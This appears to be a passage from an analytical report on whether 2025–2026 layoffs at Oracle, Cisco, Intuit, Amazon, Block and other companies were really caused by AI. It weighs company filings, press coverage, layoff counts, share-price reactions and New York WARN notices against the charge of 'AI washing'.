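Layoffs can also matter to investors beyond the money they save. In January, Danni Hewson of the investment firm AJ Bell said that many companies had to show investors "that they are making cuts elsewhere in order to fund" their AI spending (Singh, 2026, *Pinterest cuts up to 15% jobs to redirect resources to AI*). She was speaking about other companies, but her point fits Meta well. Meta's layoffs cover only 4% of the bill, but they may still persuade shareholders that managers are controlling costs.

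### Oracle's borrowing and its annual filing

Oracle sells databases and business software, and rents out computing power from its data centres. In March 2026, it began telling thousands of employees that they would lose their jobs, but gave no total at the time. PoweredByAI's *The running list* (2026), a copy of a list by the news site TechCrunch, reports that Oracle was redirecting the savings from the cuts to AI data centres.

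Oracle needed outside money far more than Meta did. On 10 June, Oracle (2026) reported that its operations had brought in $32.0 billion in the year to May, but capital spending had left it $23.7 billion short. It had raised $43 billion in debt and $5 billion by selling shares, and expected to raise about $40 billion more in the following year.

From March to May, Oracle spent $302 million less on sales and marketing, research and development, and administration than a year earlier. These costs consist largely of pay. The cost of running its cloud and software business rose by $1.88 billion. The reduction was equal to 16% of that increase, although the full effect of the layoffs would take longer to appear. Oracle attributed its higher operating income partly to "operating efficiency actions taken during the quarter".

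Oracle disclosed the size of the cuts on 22 June, when it filed its annual report (Oracle, 2026). The company had about 141,000 full-time employees at the end of May. Daily Sabah's *Oracle workforce down by 21,000 in year amid AI-led restructuring* compares this with 162,000 a year earlier, a fall of 13%. This net change reflects hiring and voluntary departures as well as layoffs, and it includes the four months before the wave of AI-linked announcements began in October 2025.

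Oracle's capital spending for the year was $55.7 billion. Its total operating expenses, including data centres, came to about $332,000 for each of its 141,000 employees. That overstates the cost of an employee, but even at that rate, 21,000 employees would cost $7 billion a year, an eighth of capital spending. Customers spared Oracle a much larger expense by prepaying for or supplying $75 billion of the hardware in its large AI contracts.

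Job cuts could do more to offset Oracle's borrowing costs. Its interest bill rose by $1.0 billion over the year, to $4.6 billion. Saving only $49,000 a year on each of the 21,000 jobs would cover the increase. The cuts could therefore plausibly help Oracle pay the interest on the debt that funded its data centres, though they could not pay for the data centres themselves.

Oracle's annual report also states that the "adoption and deployment of AI technologies across our operations have resulted" in a smaller workforce and may reduce it further. This sentence appears in a passage on the risks of restructuring, after other causes such as management changes, product changes, poor performance, new strategies and acquisitions. The same passage lists "resource redeployment" among the benefits Oracle expected from its restructurings. The filing thus doesn't separate jobs lost because AI had taken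 over the work from jobs cut because Oracle wanted to spend the money elsewhere.

The American Bazaar's *Oracle cuts 21000 jobs amid restructuring and AI expansion* (2026) notes that the company did not say how many jobs each factor accounted for. The Next Web's *Oracle cut 21,000 jobs this year* (2026) nevertheless calls the filing the most candid admission yet that AI is replacing jobs at scale. In the filing, Oracle openly admits that AI had some effect but gives no scale, since its statement would be true whether AI accounted for one job cut or 20,000.

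It is also unclear where Oracle cut the jobs. Only 49,000 of its remaining employees work in the United States, and Engadget found no figure for American job losses (*Oracle laid off 21,000 employees over the past year*, 2026).

Respondents to the Reuters/Ipsos poll could not have known about the filing, because interviewing ended on 8 June, two weeks before Oracle published it. They could have heard about the March layoffs, but at that point the layoffs were linked to AI mostly as a way to pay for data centres.

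### Cisco's "not a savings-driven restructure"

Cisco makes the equipment that connects computers, including those in AI data centres. On 13 May, it reported record quarterly revenue of $15.8 billion, up 12%, and announced it would cut fewer than 4,000 jobs, under 5% of its workforce. In an email to staff, which Cisco (2026) published, chief executive Chuck Robbins wrote that the winners of the AI era would have the discipline to "continuously shift investment" towards the areas of strongest demand. He named chips, optical equipment, security and employees' use of AI as areas for investment.

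In Cisco's *Q3FY26 Prepared Remarks* (2026), Robbins said he expected about $9 billion of AI orders from the largest cloud companies in the financial year, 4.5 times the previous year's total. AI is a product line for Cisco and needs more engineers and components. Cisco therefore earns revenue from the spending that leaves less money for payroll at companies building data centres.

An analyst from JPMorgan asked how much of the savings from the layoffs Cisco would reinvest. Mark Patterson, the chief financial officer, replied that this was "really not a savings-driven restructure". In the rest of his answer, quoted by CFO Dive, he spoke of realigning resources around the same growth areas. Cisco expected to pay up to $1 billion in restructuring charges, or roughly $250,000 for each job. Because of those charges, the layoffs might save little or nothing in the first year, which supports Patterson's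 claim for that year.

But Robbins also wrote that Cisco had to make hard decisions about its "cost structure" as well as about where it invested. MarketBeat's *Cisco Systems Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) shows that Patterson had discussed how to keep operating profit at 34% of revenue earlier in the same call. Expensive memory chips and a shift towards hardware had reduced the margin on what Cisco sold, and lower operating expenses had made up most of the difference. He said the company could do a lot to protect that 34% if the pressure continued. He did not mention layoffs in that answer, but a smaller payroll would be an obvious way to do it.

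Cisco's job cuts count as AI-attributed because the company gave investment in AI as a reason for them. Robbins said that nearly all employees used Cisco's AI assistant and that everyone in the product organisation now had access to OpenAI's coding tool Codex, but he did not connect either fact to the cuts. Fortune (2026) likewise described the cuts as moving investment towards AI, rather than as AI directly replacing work.

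### Pinterest, Autodesk and General Motors

Pinterest, a site where people collect images and ideas, was the most explicit about shifting jobs into AI work. In January, it announced that it would cut less than 15% of its workforce, which Singh calculated as fewer than 780 jobs. Deccan Chronicle's *Pinterest to Cut ‘Less Than 15%’ of Staff Amid AI Push* quotes the company's plan, from a securities filing, to shift resources to "AI-focused roles and teams that drive AI adoption and execution". Pinterest also planned to prioritize products that use AI and to reduce its office space. Neither report gives the number of new AI jobs, so it is unclear how much of the cut was meant to replace staff with people who have AI skills and how much was meant to save money. Pinterest's shares fell 3.5% in early trading after the announcement.

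Autodesk, which makes design software, gave different reasons for its job cuts than news reports did. On 22 January, it announced about 1,000 job cuts, or 7% of its workforce, mostly in sales. In Autodesk's *Organizational update to our employees* (2026), chief executive Andrew Anagnost listed three reasons in order of priority: finishing a reorganisation of sales that had begun the year before, investing in AI and cloud software, and changing corporate departments. He wrote that the cuts were not "an effort to replace people with AI".

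Autodesk's filing, quoted in Schnitger Corporation's *Autodesk to RIF 7% of staff* (2026), describes the plan as the culmination of a sales and marketing programme and separately mentions reallocating resources in some other functions. Bloomberg's *Autodesk to Cut About 7% of Staff Amid Sales Reorganization Push* (2026) put the sales reorganisation in its headline. Reuters' *Autodesk cuts 7% of workforce to redirect investments to AI, cloud* (2026) gave redirecting investment to AI and cloud as the reason in its headline, but also reported that most of the cuts would fall on sales teams.

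Six days later, Reuters' *Factbox-Corporate America continues job cuts in 2026 in efficiency push* (Basil, 2026) listed AI and cloud spending as the only reason for Autodesk's cut, omitting the sales reorganisation. Anyone who counts AI layoffs from such lists will include all 1,000 jobs, although by Autodesk's own account AI investment explains only a minority of them.

On 11 May, General Motors began dismissing 500 to 600 information technology (IT) staff, about a tenth of the department. The explanation that news outlets quoted did not mention AI. The Autopian's *General Motors is transforming its IT department* reproduces a statement in which the company said it was transforming the department "to better position the company for the future". Bloomberg's *GM to Cut Hundreds of White Collar Workers in IT Overhaul* (2026) reported that the company wanted to trim costs and make room for people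 with other technical skills.

Unnamed people linked GM's layoffs to AI. One told TechCrunch that GM was still hiring in IT, but for different skills. The American Bazaar's *GM lays off hundreds of IT workers amid AI push* (2026) lists the skills most in demand, including building AI models and agents, data engineering and writing prompts. Another unnamed person told CNBC that AI had played a role in the decision but was not the only reason, according to PoweredByAI. Without a statement from GM naming AI, the cuts do not count as AI-attributed, even if both people were right.

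After laying off 500 to 600 people, GM had about 80 open IT positions, some of them in motorsports and autonomous vehicles. It may have hired others before or since, but these openings were far too few to replace the people it laid off, so cutting costs probably mattered at least as much as gaining new skills.

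## Companies in the wave that gave other reasons

General Motors did not say publicly whether AI had played a part in its layoffs. Intuit said AI had played no part in its own, but Reuters named only Intuit when it wrote that its poll followed "a wave of AI-related job cuts".

### Intuit's denial

Intuit sells tax and accounting software, including TurboTax and QuickBooks. It announced its roughly 3,000 layoffs on 20 May 2026. Its chief executive, Sasan Goodarzi (2026), in *Architecting Intuit for a new chapter of growth*, his memo to staff, listed five changes:

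- fewer layers of management
- fewer "coordination heavy roles"
- teams closer together, which meant closing the offices in Reno, Nevada, and Woodland Hills, California
- no more duplicate jobs at TurboTax and Credit Karma, a personal finance service that Intuit had nearly finished integrating
- less spending on some products, including the email marketing service Mailchimp, to free resources for three "Big Bets"

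AI appears in the memo only in Intuit's three bets. The first was to expand its "AI-native platform", and the others were to become the main place where customers manage their money and to win more mid-sized businesses.

On the earnings call that day, Goodarzi and chief financial officer Sandeep Aujla told an analyst that the decision was "not about AI", CFO Dive reported. Analysts also asked whether Intuit planned to automate some of the dismissed employees' work, and Goodarzi insisted that it did not, according to SiliconANGLE's *Intuit cuts 17% of its staff to focus on AI* (2026). SiliconANGLE also quotes him as saying on the call, "None of it had to do with AI", but eWeek's *Intuit Cuts 3,000 Jobs, Putting Spotlight on Tech’s AI Restructuring Wave* (2026) reports that he said this on a CNBC programme.

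The denial is plausible, because most of Goodarzi's five changes would make sense at a company that had never used AI. Intuit also doesn't seem to have needed the money for AI. Goodarzi said most of the savings would go to profit and a smaller part to the growth areas, which already had enough funding. Intuit also bought back $1.6 billion of its own shares in the quarter (Estrada, 2026, *Intuit CFO on why the company is simplifying its structure*). Meta, by contrast, had stopped its buybacks while building data centres.

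Still, AI may have had some influence. Goodarzi said the growth areas had enough money because of "the productivity we see internally", but did not say where that productivity came from. According to eWeek, Aujla told the Wall Street Journal that Intuit wanted more people dealing with customers and that work "in this age" was "around managing agents" more than managing people. Intuit's shares had also fallen 41% since the start of the year, and some investors feared that customers would use AI instead of buying its software. Goodarzi replied that "people don't buy code, they buy confidence".

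Aujla told Estrada that Intuit needed less project management and fewer business operations staff. Matthew Prince had cut similar jobs at Cloudflare 13 days earlier. Prince said AI had made such staff less necessary, while Intuit's executives said a simpler structure had. Both explanations may be right, but even if they are wrong, a count of AI-attributed cuts would include Cloudflare's 1,100 and leave out Intuit's 3,000.

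### The 2024 cut and the headlines

Intuit had connected layoffs to AI much more clearly two years earlier. In July 2024 it laid off about 1,800 people, a tenth of its staff, and expected to hire at least as many over the following financial year. ABC News' *Tax preparation company Intuit to lay off 1,800* called this an AI-focused reorganisation. Estrada (2024), in *Intuit is laying off 1,800 employees*, reported that Intuit's leaders denied that the aim was to cut costs. The 2026 layoffs made the company smaller, and Aujla contrasted them with the 2024 layoffs, telling analysts that most of the savings would now go to profit.

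The press mostly treated the two layoffs as alike. Estrada wrote that the 2024 cut "was also framed around an AI reset", although neither Goodarzi's 2026 memo nor Aujla's remarks to Estrada gave AI as the reason for the new cut.

The headline of Reuters' *Intuit to cut 17% of global jobs to streamline operations, memo shows* (2026) was close to the company's own account. Reuters reported that the layoffs would also sharpen Intuit's focus on "its key bets including its AI efforts", which is accurate but mentions only one of the three bets. The website Allwork.Space republished the report as *Intuit To Cut 17% Of Workforce In Latest AI-Linked Tech Restructuring* (2026). That version also mentions Intuit's multi-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to put their AI models into Intuit's software and Intuit's tax and accounting services into ChatGPT and Claude. The agreements concern Intuit's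 products, and no executive connected them to the layoffs.

Reuters wrote its first article before the earnings call, so it could not have included the denial. Its poll story three weeks later repeated the phrase about key bets almost word for word and still left the denial out. The term "AI-related" is loose enough to be defensible, since Intuit did want to shift some resources towards AI. *Over half of Americans fear AI job loss as public anxiety rises*, another outlet's account of the poll, used stronger wording. It gave Intuit as its example of "AI-driven corporate restructuring", although Intuit's executives had said the restructuring was not driven by AI.

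### Amazon's forecast and its explanations

Amazon cut about 30,000 corporate jobs in two rounds, far more than any other US company whose layoffs the press linked to AI. Its executives' statements about AI and staffing had varied.

On 17 June 2025, Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy told staff in a memo, which the company published, that it would need fewer people for some jobs and more for others. He wrote that over the next few years "we expect that this will reduce our total corporate workforce" as AI made the company more efficient. He added that the exact outcome was hard to know.

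Four months later, on 28 October, Beth Galetti announced the first 14,000 cuts in a memo, also published by Amazon (2025). She described them as a continuation of earlier efforts to reduce bureaucracy and remove layers, and as a way to shift resources to Amazon's "biggest bets". She mentioned AI only to explain why a company that was doing well would cut jobs. She wrote that AI was helping companies innovate much faster, and that Amazon therefore had to be "organized more leanly, with fewer layers and more ownership".

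Two days after that, on the company's earnings call, an analyst asked Jassy about staffing. Jassy said the layoffs were "not really financially driven" and "not even really AI-driven, not right now, at least", according to Axios' *Amazon CEO says layoffs aren't about AI* (2025). "It's culture", he said, saying that years of fast growth had left Amazon with too many people and layers.

In her January memo, which did not mention AI, Galetti said the other 16,000 cuts completed the October reorganisation, because some teams had not finished their plans in time. She wrote that Amazon did not intend to announce broad cuts every few months, but that each team would keep reviewing its size. In an emailed statement quoted by the Daily Herald, Amazon said AI was "not the reason behind the vast majority of these reductions", but did not say how many jobs made up the rest. A tenth of the 30,000 would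 be 3,000 jobs, as many as Intuit cut altogether.

These statements can mostly be reconciled. Jassy's denial applied to October 2025, and by adding "not right now, at least", he did not withdraw his forecast for the next few years. Galetti gave AI as a reason for Amazon to move faster, but she did not write that AI had taken over anyone's work. Her memo is consistent with Jassy's denial if "AI-driven" means that software now does the work, but hard to reconcile with it if the term covers any cut a company makes because of AI.

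His claim that money was not really the motive is more doubtful. Galetti wrote about shifting resources towards investment, and Michigan Public (2025) reported that investors were putting intense pressure on Amazon to tighten its finances. The forecast may also have mattered in a way neither executive described, because a company that expects to need fewer office workers in a few years has less reason to keep surplus ones now, even if AI has not yet replaced any of them.

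Amazon's history gives Jassy's account some support. Axios reports that the company laid off 10,000 corporate employees in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, so it was cutting office jobs before AI could plausibly explain the cuts. Its total workforce had grown from about 650,000 at the start of 2019 to around 1.6 million, but most of those people work outside its offices, so that growth is a poor guide to how many layers of management Amazon had added.

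State filings also fit the denials, but they are weak evidence. Since March 2025, New York's form for reporting mass layoffs has let employers select "technological innovation or automation" as a reason. HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026) found that none of the more than 160 companies that had filed notices, including Amazon, had selected it. The National Law Review points out that New York had not amended the law itself to reflect the new question, so employers may have felt free to skip it.

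### How the press described Amazon's cuts

ABC News' *Amazon to cut at least 14,000 jobs, blames advancement in AI* (2025) presented Galetti's argument about speed as blaming AI for the cuts. Other outlets linked AI to the cuts less directly. Michigan Public wrote that Amazon was cutting staff "while it spends big on the AI race", and that it had hired heavily during the pandemic.

The October announcement also came soon after a New York Times investigation of Amazon's warehouses. According to Fortune (2025), internal plans suggested that robots could let Amazon avoid hiring some 600,000 people. Amazon replied that the plans reflected one team's view. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that, on the day of the layoffs, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, to account for the jobs that automation might eliminate. Readers could easily have connected the warehouse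 plans with the layoffs, although the layoffs were in offices.

In January, some reporters linked Amazon's layoffs to AI themselves. Fox Business ran the headline *Amazon to cut 16,000 roles as it looks to invest in AI*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) wrote that Amazon had said it planned to use generative AI to replace corporate workers. That appears to be a blunter version of Jassy's forecast, without his expectation that Amazon would need more people in other jobs.

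Reuters changed its description of Amazon's layoffs, although Amazon's own description stayed the same. The list that Basil compiled for Reuters on the day of the January cuts gave Amazon's reason as a target of trimming some 30,000 corporate workers. A Reuters report on Intuit, carried by Allwork.Space on 20 May, named Amazon, Block and Pinterest among the companies blaming layoffs on "higher efficiencies brought on by AI", though only Block had clearly said that. By 21 May, Reuters had Amazon on its list of AI-linked layoffs.

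### Nike and UPS

Nike's 775 job cuts in January mainly affected distribution centres in Tennessee and Mississippi. Fox 11 Los Angeles' *2026 layoffs* (2026) reports that the company wanted to automate more of its supply chain, while Basil's list gives the reason as consolidating Nike's operations. Neither cites AI as the reason. Machines may well have replaced some of these workers, but warehouses were automating long before ChatGPT, and conveyor belts and sorting machines do not need the kind of AI that writes code or answers customers. Nike later cut another 1,400 jobs for a different reason, a prolonged sales slump.

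In January, the parcel carrier UPS announced up to 30,000 job cuts because it was reducing its deliveries for Amazon, work that Basil describes as low-margin. Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 30,784 cuts under "contract loss" that month, and ABC 17 News' *Last month was the worst January for job cut announcements since 2009* (2026) reports that UPS accounted for most of them.

UPS had also announced 48,000 cuts in October 2025, about 34,000 of them in operations. Entrepreneur's *AI and Cost-Cutting Lead to the Worst October Layoffs in 22 Years* (2025) counted these among the October layoffs it attributed to AI and cost-cutting. But Challenger, Gray & Christmas attributed only 31,039 of all October's cuts to AI, so it cannot have attributed all the UPS cuts to AI.

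Attributing a whole month's layoffs to AI can be misleading, as January shows. According to Transport Topics' *Companies Announce Most Job Cuts for Any January Since 2009*, Amazon, UPS and Dow accounted for almost half of the cuts announced that month. Of the three, only Dow gave AI as a reason, and its 4,500 jobs were about 4% of the total.

### The counts without these companies

The main announcements that the press linked to AI total roughly 64,000 jobs, not including any at UPS. Without Amazon, Intuit and Nike, the total is about 30,000. Including Amazon's October round, because Galetti mentioned AI, would raise it to about 44,000. A stricter count would exclude all three companies and also Meta's April cut, because Meta's memo did not mention AI, and Autodesk's, because Autodesk put a sales reorganisation first. That would leave a little over 20,000.

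The Challenger count would change much less. It already leaves out most or all of Amazon's January cuts and lists UPS's under lost contracts. The firm does not say how it classified Amazon's October cuts or the layoffs at Intuit and Nike, so the table counts them all as attributed to AI, which gives the largest correction these three announcements could require.

| Count | As published | Without Amazon, Intuit and Nike |
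|---|---|---|
| Main announcements linked to AI | about 64,000 | about 30,000 |
| Challenger count, October 2025 | 31,039 | 17,039 |
| Challenger count, May 2026 | 38,579 | 35,579 |
| Challenger count, October to May | about 125,000 | about 107,000 |

Excluding these companies therefore removes more than half of the jobs on the list of well-known companies, but at most about a seventh of those in the Challenger count. October would change most, as AI's share of that month's cuts would fall from 20% to 11%. In May it would fall only from 40% to 37%.

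Excluding the three companies would also make the increase in 2026 look steeper. In the published figures, employers attributed 1.6 times as many cuts to AI in the first five months of 2026 as in all of 2025. The ratio would rise to about 2.1 with the exclusion, because Amazon's 14,000 cuts would make up a quarter of the published 2025 total.

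## The case that AI was a pretext

Amazon, Intuit and Nike appeared on lists of AI layoffs mainly because reporters put them there. Sceptics argue that even companies that did blame AI, such as Block and Snap, used it as an excuse for layoffs they wanted for other reasons. They call this AI washing, but disagree about how many of the layoffs it explains.

### Who made the charge

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made the most sweeping version of this argument. He told the 20VC podcast that "essentially, every large company is overstaffed", by at least 25% and in many cases by 75%, according to *Marc Andreessen says AI layoffs are a farce* (Angelo, 31 March 2026). He blamed hiring after the pandemic began, and called AI the "silver bullet excuse" for undoing it. He said that until December 2025 AI was not good enough to do any of the jobs companies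 were cutting.

That date weakens his argument. It might rule out AI as the cause of layoffs in autumn 2025, but not of Block's in February or Cloudflare's in May. The heads of both companies said their tools changed in late 2025. Even for 2025 the claim is too broad, because Salesforce's AI agents were handling half of its customer conversations by August. Angelo reports no data behind Andreessen's percentages.

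Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, was more cautious. In February he told CNBC-TV18 that some people were "blaming AI for layoffs that they would otherwise do", but that there was also "some real displacement" and he did not know the exact percentage (Fortune, 2026). Later accounts that quote only the first part make him sound more sceptical than he was.

The consultancy Oxford Economics had raised the same suspicion on 7 January in *Evidence of an AI-driven shakeup of job markets is patchy* (2026), which concluded that firms did not appear to be replacing workers with AI on a significant scale. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI layoffs are looking more and more like corporate fiction*, sets out the researchers' reasoning. Employers had attributed only 4.5% of the cuts they announced in the first 11 months of 2025 to AI, and more than four times as many to market and economic conditions. If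 AI were replacing workers on a large scale, output per remaining worker should have been growing faster, but its growth had slowed. The researchers also thought that blaming AI gave investors a more positive message than admitting to weak demand or past over-hiring.

The 4.5% figure soon went out of date, since employers cited AI for 22% of the cuts they announced from January to May 2026. But citing AI more often doesn't show that AI caused the cuts. The productivity argument counts against mass replacement, but it cannot show whether a particular employer told the truth. Lichtenberg cites the researchers' figure of 1.5 million to 1.8 million Americans losing their jobs in any month, so 55,000 cuts over 11 months are far too few to affect national productivity, whether or not AI caused them.

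On firms' motives, Oxford Economics wrote only that it suspected some of making their layoffs sound better than they were. Angelo (2026), in *Block CEO Jack Dorsey lays off nearly half of his staff*, restated this suspicion as a finding that many layoffs described as AI-related resulted from over-hiring.

Peter Cappelli, a professor of management at the Wharton School, told Fortune that companies' own announcements did not support the headlines blaming AI. The companies had written only that they expected AI to cover the work, he said: "Hadn't done it. They're just hoping." His description fits HP's savings forecast and Dorsey's reference to tools that Block was still building, but not Salesforce, which reported work its agents had already done.

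Two labour economists reached similar views in August, after the Reuters/Ipsos poll. The Irish Times' *Is AI really responsible for recent job cuts* (2026), a reprint of a Financial Times article, reports that Carl-Benedikt Frey of the Oxford Internet Institute had seen no compelling evidence that these firms were automating a lot of work. He believed many of the cuts were meant to impress investors. Lisa Simon, chief economist at the workforce data firm Revelio Labs, did not find the big announcements credible either, but she thought AI was helping companies manage with fewer new hires. If she is right, most of the jobs lost to AI do not appear in layoff announcements.

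### What managers told surveys

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, published the most detailed version of the case on 11 June, the day after Reuters reported its poll. In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (2026), they examined layoffs at Block, Snap and Intuit and concluded that stories of mass AI layoffs in software were classic AI washing.

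Snap is the best example for those who say AI was a pretext. Its chief executive, Evan Spiegel, featured AI prominently in his layoff memo, but an activist investor had already been campaigning for cost cuts. Snap had lost money in every full year since it went public in 2017. The layoffs included about 150 people in various roles in the augmented-reality division, whereas a company replacing staff with AI would be expected to cut programmers and similar jobs throughout the business. It is fair to accuse Spiegel of exaggerating AI's part, but he did not hide the financial motive. The same memo promised more than $500 million in annual savings.

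Narayanan and Kapoor cite Naoko Takeda, a data scientist at Block who saw "very limited gains in productivity" from AI and turned down a 75% pay rise to stay. Her account matters because she worked with the tools, but she was one employee on one team. Intuit shouldn't be grouped with the other two companies, because its executives denied any link to AI.

They also cite three surveys or sets of interviews that reach beyond software:

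- 59% of US hiring managers admitted that they emphasised AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes, because it went down better than financial constraints.
- J. P. Gownder, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, said that nine in ten companies preparing supposedly AI-driven layoffs had no mature AI application ready to do the work.
- In a Harvard Business Review survey of more than 1,000 executives around the world, 21% had made large staff reductions in anticipation of AI, while 2% had made large reductions because of AI they were actually using.

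The 59% is the most direct evidence of AI washing, because the managers were describing their own behaviour. But managers can emphasise AI's role without inventing it, and the question also covered hiring freezes. The executives' answers suggest that some companies dismissed people because they expected AI to do their work soon. Those companies may be making a mistake, but AI is still their real reason, so Cappelli's "just hoping" describes them better than "pretext" does. Their cuts show only what executives believed about AI, not what it can do.

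### Over-hiring at Block and Meta

If companies were using AI as an excuse to cut people they should never have hired, their workforces ought to have grown during the pandemic and then shrunk back towards their old size. The Block figures in the table come from the company data site TickerLeague, except for the last, which is Block's own. Meta's figures come from its published results. Meta's last figure subtracts the 8,000 layoffs but ignores new hires and resignations.

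| | Block | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2019 | 3,835 | 44,942 |
| Peak | 12,985 (end of 2023) | 87,314 (September 2022) |
| Before the 2026 cut | 10,205 | 77,986 |
| After the 2026 cut | about 6,000 | about 70,000 |
| Change from 2019 | 56% larger | 56% larger |

Neither company shrank below its pre-pandemic size. Block returned to roughly its size at the end of 2020, when it had 5,477 employees. It reversed about three quarters of its growth from 2019 to its peak, while Meta reversed about two fifths.

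Sceptics can point to Block's earlier staffing limits and job cuts. The Decoder's *Block cuts nearly half its workforce as Dorsey credits AI* reports that in November 2023 the company limited itself to 12,000 employees until the business had grown much faster than the workforce. It met the limit in 2024 partly by merging teams that did the same work. LayoffCheck's *Block Layoffs*, an unofficial tracker, lists seven rounds of cuts between October 2023 and February 2026. The technology writer Om Malik called the last round "pure theater". Malik (2026) quotes Dorsey telling staff earlier that month that a sizable portion of them had been "phoning it in". He argues that an unproductive workforce is the fault of the chief executive who built it and has nothing to do with AI.

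Dorsey partly conceded this in a post on X, writing "yes we over-hired during covid" (quoted in Stocktwits' *Block Stock Rips Toward Best Day In 4 Years After Layoffs*). He said that he had wrongly built separate organisations for Square and Cash App, and that Block had corrected this in mid-2024. But he denied that over-hiring was the whole story, because Block had also expanded into lending and banking.

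Amrita Ahuja, Block's chief financial officer, responded, "I don't think this is about bloat" (Estrada, 2026, *Block’s CFO explains the AI leaps over 18 months*). She said Block earned about $500,000 in gross profit per employee in 2019 and roughly the same while it grew to around 13,000 people. If the new employees had been idle, that figure should have fallen. She said it then rose to about $750,000 in 2024 and $1 million in 2025, and would reach about $2 million in 2026 if Block met its targets.

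Her figures are a reasonable answer to the claim that thousands of people had nothing to do, though Dorsey's post conflicts with them by describing gross profit per employee as flat through 2024. The figures are weaker evidence of AI's effect. That measure also rises when a company earns more from loans, as Block did, without anyone working faster. Most of the increase planned for 2026 comes from the layoffs. Dividing 2025's gross profit among 6,000 people instead of 10,205 already gives about $1.7 million each.

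Ahuja also said that Block's AI agent, goose, had been in use inside the company for about 18 months, and that one model for judging lending risk, which used to take a full quarter to build, had taken a fraction of that time. Estrada reports a 40% improvement per engineer since September, but the wording doesn't make clear whether this measures output or use of AI tools. If it measures output, Block could have done the same engineering with 29% fewer engineers, but it cut its whole workforce by 41%, including many people who were not engineers.

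Over-hiring explains why Block had people it could do without, but not why it laid off 4,000 of them in February 2026, about 20 months after Dorsey says he had fixed the company's structure. Either better tools or a wish to impress shareholders could explain the timing.

The over-hiring argument is weaker for Meta. The company had already cut its workforce to 67,317 by the end of 2023, and it then added more than 10,000 people, more than it laid off in April. If Meta had too many employees in 2026, it had mostly hired them after the pandemic, while it was already investing heavily in AI. Its layoff memo also did not mention AI, so it is hard to argue that the memo used AI as a pretext.

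### Share prices after the announcements

Frey and Oxford Economics both think companies blame AI to please investors. Block, whose shares rose after it announced layoffs, is the obvious example. Reports of the rise range from about 17% to 25%, probably because they use prices from different times. LayoffCheck reports a gain of 5% on the day of the announcement and 16.8% the day after.

Cloudflare gave much the same explanation for its layoffs and got the opposite reaction. Its shares fell nearly 19% in after-hours trading, The American Bazaar reports. Intuit's shares also fell sharply after its May announcement. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, could point to record revenue, and Angelo reports that he said the company had a record number of open positions in "areas that drive growth". These are his best replies to the charge that he was disguising bad news. But a growing company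 can still have surplus staff, and may find it harder than a struggling one to explain laying them off.

None of these three price movements shows what investors thought of the layoffs, because all three companies published quarterly results at the same time. Block also forecast that its profit would grow by 54% in 2026. Cloudflare's quarterly revenue beat analysts' expectations by almost $18 million, but its forecast for the next quarter was slightly below what analysts expected, and its shares had already risen a lot that year. Their 19% fall might reflect the forecast, the high starting price, the layoffs or all three. Intuit's denial also makes it a poor test of whether investors reward companies for blaming AI.

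In an event study, researchers subtract the overall market's movement from each company's share-price change, then average the results across many announcements. Good and bad news unrelated to the layoffs should then largely cancel out.

The Financial Times found that fewer than half of the job-cut announcements in the past year led to a rise in the share price the next day, according to The Irish Times. Over the following 30 trading days, companies that cited AI did almost 10% worse than the Nasdaq, an American share index with many technology companies. That is hard to reconcile with Andy Challenger's remark in January that the market appeared to be rewarding companies that mentioned AI.

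But the result does not show that mentioning AI harmed the companies. Many of them made software, and investors had been selling software shares all year for fear that AI would hurt the business, so these companies' shares might have lagged the index whatever they said. Isolating the effect of mentioning AI would require a comparison with similar companies that cut jobs without mentioning it, which the article does not include.

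The finding also doesn't settle the question of motive, since an executive may blame AI in the hope of a reward and not get it. Cappelli told Lichtenberg about research on an older version of the tactic, in which companies announced layoffs they never carried out because the news raised their share prices. Investors eventually noticed, and the announcements stopped raising prices.

### What employers told New York

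Unlike a press release, which is addressed partly to investors, a layoff notice goes to the state. New York's Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires large employers to file one 90 days before a mass layoff. An employer who ticks the form's box for "technological innovation or automation" must name the technology.

Almost no employers have ticked the box. By February 2026, 162 employers had reported layoffs affecting about 28,300 workers without ticking it, according to Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI*. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were among them, HR Grapevine reports.

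By late May 2026 only the coffee company Nespresso had ticked the box, the state's labour department told Narayanan and Kapoor. Its notice covered 46 people, about 0.2% of the workers laid off in the period. Singla dates the notice to 13 January in *Premium Coffee Machine Maker Nespresso to Lay Off 46*, so the counts published in February should have included it. Perhaps the counts missed it, or Nespresso changed its answer later.

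The National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) still repeated the figure of zero on 18 May, as did *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) on 3 December. Both could be right that no employer has named AI specifically, because the box also covers robots and other machinery, and Narayanan and Kapoor do not say which technology Nespresso named.

The evidence does not support the sceptics' view that the empty boxes prove companies tell investors one thing and the government another. Amazon, the best-known filer, had publicly denied that AI was behind most of its layoffs, so its answer on the form matched what it had told the press. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had talked about adopting AI, which is different from blaming layoffs on it. Showing that a company contradicted itself would require a notice from an employer such as Block or Snap with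 the box left empty, and these accounts include no such notice.

Employers also had reasons to leave the box empty even if AI had played a part. Besides doubting that they have to answer, they may not know what counts as automation or whether AI has to be the only cause, as The National Law Review notes. Citing AI could also damage their reputations. Bloomberg Government's *AI's Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (2025) identified employers' reluctance to admit AI job losses as an obstacle before the question appeared on the form. Sarah Rodehorst, who runs the layoff-software company Onwards HR, later told Bloomberg that there was "real reputational risk" in attributing a layoff to AI, according to Onwards HR's *New York State Updates WARN Notices to Identify Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025).

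Companies can argue that they have little reason to blame AI falsely, because doing so risks public anger. But an employer may care more about shareholders than about the public, at least for a while. By November 2025, companies seemed to be growing more willing to cite AI. Bloomberg Government's *Companies Are Warming Up to Saying AI Is the Reason* (2025) gave the airline Lufthansa and the Dutch bank ING as examples of companies that had recently included AI among their reasons for cutting jobs. Both had less to lose by citing AI if other companies were doing so too.

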